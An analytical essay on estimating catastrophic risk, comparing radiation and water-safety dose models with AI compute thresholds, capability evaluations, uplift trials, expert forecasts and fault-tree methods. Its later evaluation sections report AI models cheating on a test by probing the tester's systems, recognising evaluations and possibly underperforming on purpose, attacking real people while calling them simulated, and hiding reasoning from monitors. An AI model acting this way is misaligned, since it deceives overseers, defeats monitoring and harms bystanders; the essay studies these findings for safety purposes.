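In May 2025, an executive order by President Trump called the linear no-threshold model "flawed" and told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider specific radiation limits in its place. The commission's July 2026 proposal kept the model. Pappas reports that the commission found "no consensus-supported, regulation ready alternative." The proposal also kept the dose limits and would drop only the separate duty to reduce doses below them as far as is reasonable. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the commission expected to finish the rule within months. A month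 later, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the commission was still preparing the change.

The model survived an order from a president who wanted it removed, mainly because the commission needs some formula to connect dose with risk. The proposal itself uses one to estimate that 1 mSv every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. That increase matches a risk of 5 percent per sievert, applied to seventy years of exposure.

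Critics of the limits can use the same formula to quantify their case. David Richardson, the epidemiologist who led the INWORKS analysis, told Pappas that a worker who received the US maximum of 50 mSv every year would add 20 percentage points to their lifetime cancer risk. The 5 percent coefficient would give 12.5 points over fifty years. Richardson's figure is higher, probably because it includes cancers that people survive. Both figures are far above the one death per 1,000 workers that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration treats as a significant risk.

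The disputed estimates of the risk from 1 mSv range from zero, if the critics are right, to about 2 in 10,000, if the steeper slope among low-dose workers is real and holds for everyone. The higher estimate uses a coefficient about four times the official one. Regulators do not know where in this range the true risk lies, but cancer counts rule out a much higher one.

### Rats, wells and drinking water

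Water regulators extrapolate much further from their evidence. For example, WHO used rat experiments to derive its guideline value for bromate, a by-product of disinfecting water with ozone. In the main experiment, the rats with the highest dose drank water containing about 300 milligrams of bromate per litre, and many developed tumours. Toxicologists fitted a curve to the results and cautiously estimated its slope near zero dose as a lifetime cancer risk of 0.19 for every milligram of bromate per kilogram of body weight per day.

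By calculation, a risk of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a dose of about 0.00005 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, or 0.003 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram adult. Someone who drinks two litres a day reaches that dose if the water contains 1.6 micrograms per litre, which WHO rounds to 2. The rats given the highest dose drank water about 150,000 times as concentrated.

An animal test cannot directly measure a risk as low as the tolerated level. If none of 50 rats develops a tumour, we can conclude only that the risk is below about 6 percent, by the rule of three from the previous section. That is 6,000 times the level WHO aims at. Regulators therefore estimate the risk at low doses by extending a curve fitted to results from higher doses, and the estimate depends heavily on which curve they choose. Suppose a dose gives 10 percent of animals cancer, and a regulator wants to know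 the risk at one ten-thousandth of that dose. The estimate is 1 in 100,000 if risk is proportional to dose, but 1 in a billion if it is proportional to the square of the dose. Results from high doses alone may fit both curves almost equally well, and WHO chooses the more cautious kind. The estimate also assumes that a person responds as a rat does.

Toxicologists have human evidence for arsenic, but the 1-in-100,000 risk level still did not decide its guideline value. Villagers in south-western Taiwan drank for decades from wells that often contained several hundred micrograms per litre, and doctors found clear excesses of bladder and lung cancer. WHO's guidelines cite a straight-line extrapolation from such populations to the current guideline value of 10 micrograms per litre, which gives about 30 extra cancers per 10,000 women and 37 per 10,000 men. These risks are roughly 300 to 370 times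 the 1-in-100,000 level, but WHO keeps the value as a provisional one because removing more arsenic is difficult.

Risk estimates for radiation and drinking water are "statistically grounded" in a weaker sense than those for airliner crashes. Researchers counted harms at high exposure, then used a model to estimate harms at exposures too low for a direct count. The estimate is more trustworthy when the exposure gap is smaller and the people or animals studied better represent those at risk. By these criteria, the radiation coefficient is solid, while the bromate coefficient is an educated guess that leans towards caution.

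Both extensions run downwards, from exposures at which researchers have counted harms towards zero exposure, where the added risk is zero by definition. This is an advantage because the tolerated level then lies between two known points.

### Training compute as a dose

Of the many measurements of frontier AI, training compute most resembles a dose. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can count it, it means the same thing at every company, and inspectors can estimate it from the chips used and how long they ran. Lawmakers have used it for these reasons. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵.

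Compute is a good measure of dose only if models with the same compute are about equally dangerous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, gives evidence against this. He writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that some of these were among the most capable models anywhere. He attributes recent progress more to better training methods than to added compute. Outside estimates of Anthropic's compute were typically too high, he reports, so even measurements of compute are less reliable in practice than they sound.

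Most of a leading developer's models in 2026 would thus fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this bad news for proposed treaties that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more compute. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Compute also remains useful for identifying which companies could build a frontier model, which is rather like knowing which buildings contain radioactive material.

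Kaplan's article is mainly about a different candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text in the first stage of its training. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but objected to relying on loss, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and follow instructions.

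*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reproduces figures from the article that illustrate the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 scores lower than o3 (137 against 149), although its much lower loss (0.876 against 0.902) should make it the stronger model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

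Kaplan also worried that developers can shift the loss by changing the training data or the measurement format, and that a limit on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Radiation protection had a similar problem, since alpha particles and neutrons do more damage than X-rays for the same absorbed energy. The sievert solves it by weighting each kind of radiation by the harm it does, so an operator gains nothing by swapping one for another. Nobody can construct such weights for AI training without first knowing how much harm each kind of training leads to. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the loss curves fall but not the values themselves.

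### What a capability score measures

Capability evaluations, which test what a finished model can do, avoid these problems because they don't depend on how the developer built it. Government testers have a good deal of experience with them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 leading systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

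A capability score supplies only the exposure half of the risk calculation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes such scores as inputs to a risk model, whose output would be in units of harm and likelihood. The paper lists a validated link between laboratory tests and real-world risk as something the field has yet to develop.

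Tests of AI capability also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a test of general knowledge from 2020, once separated models well, with GPT-2 scoring 32.4 percent and GPT-3 43.9 percent. By 2025, GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93 percent, as Understanding AI explains. Developers stopped reporting MMLU scores. Testers can write harder questions, but that changes the scale, so results on the new test are not comparable with those on the old one.

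Tests for dangerous abilities have the same difficulty. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 did not cross the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The testing organisation METR reported that abilities that could speed up AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

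A low score can also reflect the tester's lack of skill. Testers have to find the instructions, tools and number of attempts that bring out a model's abilities, a process called elicitation. A radiation badge records exposure without this step. If the model refuses dangerous requests and the testers cannot switch the refusals off, they learn little about what it would do for someone who could. Users then have months to find methods that the testers did not try in a few weeks. Capability evaluations can therefore show that a model has an ability, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has warned that these evaluations are not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expect of them.

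Some errors go the other way, because a model can cheat and get a score it has not earned. AISI runs a monitor to catch attempts to cheat, and treats the number it catches as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some. In one case AISI describes, testers had accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve. The model wrote a program on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. That attempt still gave evidence of what the model would do.

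### Trials that come closest to a coefficient

Uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, provide AI's closest equivalent to a coefficient. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes a basic design in which novices try to simulate the central steps of, for example, a biological attack, with or without a model. Researchers then compare how often each group succeeds.

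*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in biology, conducted in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either leading language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted real laboratory tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

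Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, but it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that access to a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 may therefore have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

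The range is wide because of the number of participants. If 6 percent of novices finish the sequence unaided and a model doubles that rate, a trial needs about 350 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial would be expensive but feasible, unlike a study of a billion people. It would need far fewer participants if models enabled most novices to succeed.

The choice of outcome to measure matters at least as much. Also in 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those with the company's Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The groups were small and the models were not identical to those in the laboratory trial, so the two results do not strictly conflict. But a regulator would estimate a substantial effect from the written plans and an uncertain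 one from the laboratory trial. Laboratory work deserves more weight because it is closer to the actual danger.

Both trials measured success at a stage well before any attack, so neither counted harm. Radiation researchers could count cancers directly, so they did not need to know how a broken strand of DNA becomes a tumour.

The radiation coefficient also stays valid for decades. A sievert has roughly the same effect on a human body in 2026 as it did in 1945, so data from the atomic-bomb survivors are still useful after eighty years. An uplift estimate, by contrast, applies to particular models with particular safeguards, used by people with a particular level of practice. Developers had already replaced the models tested in the laboratory trial by the time it was published in early 2026.

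Repeated trials could reduce this problem. If researchers ran the same laboratory tasks with a weak, a middling and a strong model, they could plot practical success against test scores, which would give them a real dose-response curve for one step on the route to harm. But regulators are interested in the next model, which will probably be stronger than any on the curve. AI researchers would therefore have to extrapolate upwards, beyond their data, whereas radiation scientists extrapolate down towards a known zero. A curve that is flat among weak models may become steep once a model can correct all of a novice's mistakes.

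### Tests that the model recognises

Tests of AI models have a further weakness, because a model, unlike a radiation badge or a water sample, can behave differently when it is being tested. AI models increasingly detect when this is happening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

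A model might wonder whether it is being tested in nearly every case and still behave the same way throughout. Anthropic's own measurements address whether this awareness affects behavior. Investigators examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company published little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

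That omission matters more than the 43 percent. A badge that always reads 20 percent too low is still usable if the laboratory knows the error and can correct for it. If developers could show that a model misbehaves three times as often when it does not recognise that it is being tested, a regulator could multiply the test result by three. Without such an estimate, the error could be negligible or could account for most of the result. The concern applies mainly to tests of behaviour, but a model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could also do badly on purpose.

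A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During a hacking evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model has written that nothing is real. This is sensible, since a developer could otherwise dismiss every bad result as a product of the test.

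Evaluators know about much of this only because models write out their reasoning, and that reasoning is becoming a less dependable source. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take up to about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

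A figure lower than 96 percent would therefore be hard to interpret. If a later model wrote about being in a test in only 10 percent of cases, it might be less suspicious than Mythos 5.2, or equally suspicious without writing it down.

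## Estimating the probability of an event with no precedent

AI developers have no record of past AI catastrophes and no coefficient for converting a capability score into expected deaths, so anyone who wants a probability has to estimate it some other way. Many people already have a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which insiders call their "p(doom)." In September 2026, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon published a resignation post, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or sometimes far higher.

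Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that no scientific method exists for determining the odds of AI "doom", a word some people use for literal extinction and others for something broader. To compare such an estimate with a numeric risk level, a regulator would need to know which event it described and have some reason to believe it.

### Three ways to justify a probability

The best-known case against basing policy on probabilities of AI extinction comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reason that officials who restrict people's freedom must be able to explain why, so any probability officials act on needs a justification that a sceptic could examine. They recognise three kinds of justification and argue that estimates of AI extinction risk have none of them.

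The most common basis for estimating a probability is past frequency. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called the reference class, and the estimate might change by 20 percent if the insurer picks a different set of drivers. For AI extinction, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They accept that the insurer's problem differs from this one only in degree, because no event has a single correct reference class.

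A reliable theory can make up for missing cases. No one has observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. An equivalent theory for AI would have to predict technical progress and how governments respond to it. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but their estimates do not cover whether people would keep control of it.

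That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster can defend by citing a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record cannot establish skill at estimating the probability of AI catastrophe.

Their conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. They largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events and do not mind companies using such forecasts, but they object to governments restricting AI development because of those forecasts.

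### What forecasters have estimated

Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in a particular danger, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent.

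Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation about how AI might take over, but no quantitative models. The organisers' briefing material listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 percent, which may have influenced the experts' final estimates.

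Newer surveys cover different events. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters answered questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years. Another was about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential security, many of them leading figures in AI safety, estimated the probability of extinction or permanent loss of human power.

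| Date | Who answered | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| February 2026 | Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| May–June 2026 | Experts, assuming slow AI progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
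| May–June 2026 | Experts, assuming rapid AI progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| May–June 2026 | Experts | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |
| May–June 2026 | Superforecasters | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 70% |

These figures do not form a trend, because the questions and the respondents changed. The summit attendees had gathered because they worry about existential risk, so their high median is unsurprising. But the table suggests that forecasters disagree more about extinction than about smaller disasters. Experts and superforecasters give similar answers for an event that kills 50 people, and the superforecasters are slightly more pessimistic. For extinction, the experts' median in 2022 was eight times the superforecasters'. Harm on the scale of a plane crash has many precedents, and people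 with different views about AI can reason about it in much the same way.

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe can depend more on how "catastrophe" is defined than on which experts are asked. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent. However, they overlap heavily, and "catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08 percent if progress was slow and 1 percent if it was rapid. If both surveys were quoted as the risk of "AI catastrophe",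 their figures could differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Whether a good record would help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, for rare events, a regulator faced with such a spread cannot rely on whoever has forecast best in the past. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Their methods give different forecasts only for events with a true probability below 1 percent, and even there the difference in expected score is small.

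Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes severely, the better forecaster's average advantage is about 0.0001 points. Luck shifts an average over *N* forecasts by roughly √(0.1/*N*), which drops well below that advantage only when *N* is around a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the advantage is smaller and *N* has to be around a trillion.

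These huge numbers depend on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions about events rarer than 1 in 100, about a thousand questions would be enough under either rule. A forecaster who gives 1 percent to events with a true probability of 1 in a million would be exposed sooner, because the forecasts imply that about three of 300 such events would happen, when almost certainly none would. Researchers can therefore detect exaggerated tail risks wherever they can collect several hundred independent rare events. They cannot do this for AI extinction, because nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of it and there are not several hundred similar events to collect.

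By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on those questions with their views on long-term risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. A regulator who trusted only the most accurate participants would still have faced much the same range of views.

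Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the superforecasters' estimates deserved the most weight, if any did, because earlier research found that trained generalists do better than specialists. The results give little support for this. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters were more surprised by AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the specialists 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, against 24.6 percent for the specialists. Underestimating progress does not prove that the superforecasters underestimated the risk of extinction, but the two judgments are connected, because they more than quadrupled their extinction estimates when asked to assume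 that AI would match human abilities by 2070.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some in the AI safety community treat a high p(doom) as a sign of commitment. Forecasters also know that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. These biases are plausible, but so are biases in the other direction, such as researchers' reluctance to think badly of their own work. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons for underestimation because, they argue, the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. But that principle is about who must justify a policy, so it doesn't help estimate the risk.

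### The case for giving a number anyway

Defenders of forecasting answer that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and a reader cannot tell whether negligible means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Numbers can also be misread. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. But readers can see the misunderstanding because she gave a figure, and would have missed it if she had only called herself an optimist.

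Numerical estimates also make it easier to see when forecasters change their minds. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. Readers of the site could watch the estimate rise while newspapers published confident articles on both sides of the question.

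Forecasts about AI also change with events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 panellists rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, nine months after they first used it. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, narrowing the gap between the two groups.

Evidence changes forecasts of extinction much less. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds, but expected one of the best they found to close the roughly 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. They were much closer on the chance of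 a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon such harm might come, and regulators cannot expect the next few years of news to settle it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Like people estimating AI risk, those engineers had no large statistical trials. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, a decision-maker has to use rough expert estimates because nothing else is available. The comparison is fair in principle, but the engineers had 24 earlier flights to draw on, some of which had come back with damaged seals of the kind that later failed. They were much closer to having a reference class than anyone estimating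 the probability of human extinction from AI.

Doubting a probability is different from showing that it is too high. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that they call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a confident judgment about an uncertain risk. Uncertainty about which estimate to trust can even favour the higher one. Suppose one forecaster says 10 percent, another says 1 in a million, and a regulator has no idea which is right. Giving each equal weight produces about 5 percent. Even a regulator who was 99 percent sure that the second forecaster was right would arrive at about 1 in 1,000. To get close to 1 in a million, the regulator would need a stronger reason to dismiss the first forecaster than the unreliability of the evidence.

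### Looking for a reference class

Some researchers have tried to estimate a starting probability from past cases, despite the poor fit. The most systematic attempt, the economist Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects classes of events to which the arrival of superhuman AGI might belong and measures how often events in each class led to extinction or serious failure. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

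| Reference class | What he counted | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species appears | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | Close to 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing everyone | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
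| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. He presents these numbers as starting points to adjust using other evidence.

The estimate in the row for earlier inventions depends heavily on judgment. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical starting assumption under which *n* inventions without an extinction imply a risk of 0.5/(*n* + 1) for the next one. With about 80 inventions, the risk is 0.6 percent; with about seven, it is a little over 6 percent. Counting nuclear weapons and nuclear power as one invention therefore gives a higher risk than counting them as two. Another common starting assumption would nearly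 double both percentages.

The reference class of product defects poses a different problem because it includes the US standard for acceptable cancer risk. That standard sets how much harm to tolerate rather than measuring how often products fail. A regulator who used this class to estimate AI risk, and then compared the estimate with a tolerable level, would partly be comparing that level with itself.

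Freitas-Groff replies to sceptics that reference classes at least show what a person must believe to reach a high or low probability. Anyone near 1 in 10,000 is treating AI as one more alleged threat, like an asteroid, while anyone near 1 in 6 is giving weight to what humans did to other large animals. I think this is a good use of reference classes, but a regulator still can't tell from it which comparison is right, and the two ends of his range differ by a factor of more than 1,500.

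### Extinctions that nobody survives to count

Records of past catastrophes may have a built-in gap, because a species cannot find its own extinction in its history. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. (The word "anthropic" here refers to human existence and has nothing to do with the company.)

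Each of 1,000 hypothetical inhabited planets has a 50 percent chance of being hit by a large asteroid, and inhabitants survive on only one in ten of the planets hit. The asteroids hit 500 planets and leave survivors on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only those 50 have an impact in their history. If the inhabitants pooled their records and took the frequency at face value, they would estimate the chance of an impact at about 9 percent instead of 50 percent.

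The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that this biases our own estimates. Crisford, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that the simple estimate from past frequency is probably sound, but he acknowledges that so many capable people disagree that he may have missed something.

Extending the example gives the gist of such a reply. Suppose we add 1,000 safer planets, each with only a 2 percent chance of an impact. There are now 500 dangerous planets and 980 safe ones with no impact in their history, so the inhabitants of a planet with a clean history should put the odds that it is a safe one at about two to one. Those numbers would be the same if every impact were survivable, so the deadliness of impacts does not change what a clean history implies. A patient who wakes up after an operation has some evidence that it was safe, even though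 she could not have observed her own death. The same reasoning answers a believer in the shadow who objects that we could only ever have found ourselves on a surviving planet.

The dispute changes little for AI. *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts that the bias exists but finds that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100. Even multiplying Freitas-Groff's average for known extinction threats by 100 would raise it only from 0.005 to 0.5 percent, which is within the range of his other classes.

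### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Analysts can divide the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, instead of estimating the overall probability directly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which used it on a large scale to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works.

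The research group SaferAI has adapted these methods to AI. In the scheme that Touzet and colleagues describe, analysts write out the causal path from a hazard to a harm, then assign a likelihood and a severity to each step. One simple formula they review multiplies the probabilities that a model has a dangerous ability, that someone misuses the ability if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm.

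When data are missing, experts can estimate the probabilities. In one study, Malcolm Murray showed cybersecurity experts hacking tasks that a language model could solve, in order of increasing difficulty. At each level of difficulty, he asked how likely attackers with that model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. Experts can give a range for each step, and a computer then samples thousands of combinations from those ranges to show how the overall result varies.

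This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. An expert who has seen many break-ins has some basis for estimating whether an attacker will get past a particular defence, even if nobody has a basis for estimating the end of civilisation. Cybersecurity also has an established catalogue of attack steps. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that biological weapons and loss of control have no equivalent catalogue, so the method is least useful for these harms, which are the ones forecasters worry about most.

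Multiplying the probabilities of each step can be misleading because the steps may succeed together, just as an aircraft's backup systems can fail together. Suppose an attack has four steps and each has a 10 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. But suppose success depends mostly on how capable the attacker's AI model is. There is a 10 percent chance that the model can complete each step nine times in ten, and otherwise it completes each only about once in 90 tries. Each step still has an average success rate of 10 percent, but the attack now succeeds about 6.6 percent of the time, more than 600 times as often.

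This pattern is likely in AI because a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, which they say is rarely justified. Analysts can represent the connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, or with a copula, a function that describes how strongly several uncertain quantities move together. But a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be connected, and analysts have hardly any data for estimating those connections.

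Paths that nobody thought of are harder to account for. If analysts estimate ten scenarios at 1 in 10,000 each, the total is about 1 in 1,000. But if those ten make up only a tenth of the risk, the true total is about 1 in 100. Participants at the workshop suggested that, for this reason, many current methods produce something closer to a lower bound. Estimates for individual scenarios can still be too high, since many models leave out any new steps defenders would take during an attack.

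Analysts cannot check the final estimate. An insurer can compare a flood model with decades of floods, but a model of AI catastrophe could be properly tested only if the catastrophe occurred. Analysts can check some parts separately, such as how often people fall for fraudulent emails, and can see whether the answer changes greatly when they change an uncertain input. Some have also tried using language models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues consider this circular, because the models would be estimating the danger of a system of their own kind.

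Stepwise models are better for comparing safeguards than for proving that a risk is low. Two models may give estimates of the expected damage from cyberattacks that differ tenfold, yet both may show that blocking a certain step would prevent more damage than any other measure. To show compliance with a numeric risk level, a developer would need a trustworthy upper bound on the risk, which a list of known scenarios does not provide.

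### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this observation into a formula while examining claims that particle colliders could not destroy the world. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

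The total probability is the risk if the argument is sound, times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed, times the chance that it is flawed. A safety report normally gives only the risk if the argument is sound, and omits the other three quantities.

| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
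| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10 |

The top row is Ord and colleagues' example. In the first three rows, almost all the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the calculated risk to 1 in a trillion would make no noticeable difference. In the last row, the possibility of a flaw hardly matters. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, but a calculated risk of 1 in a billion can be too high by at most 1 in a billion.

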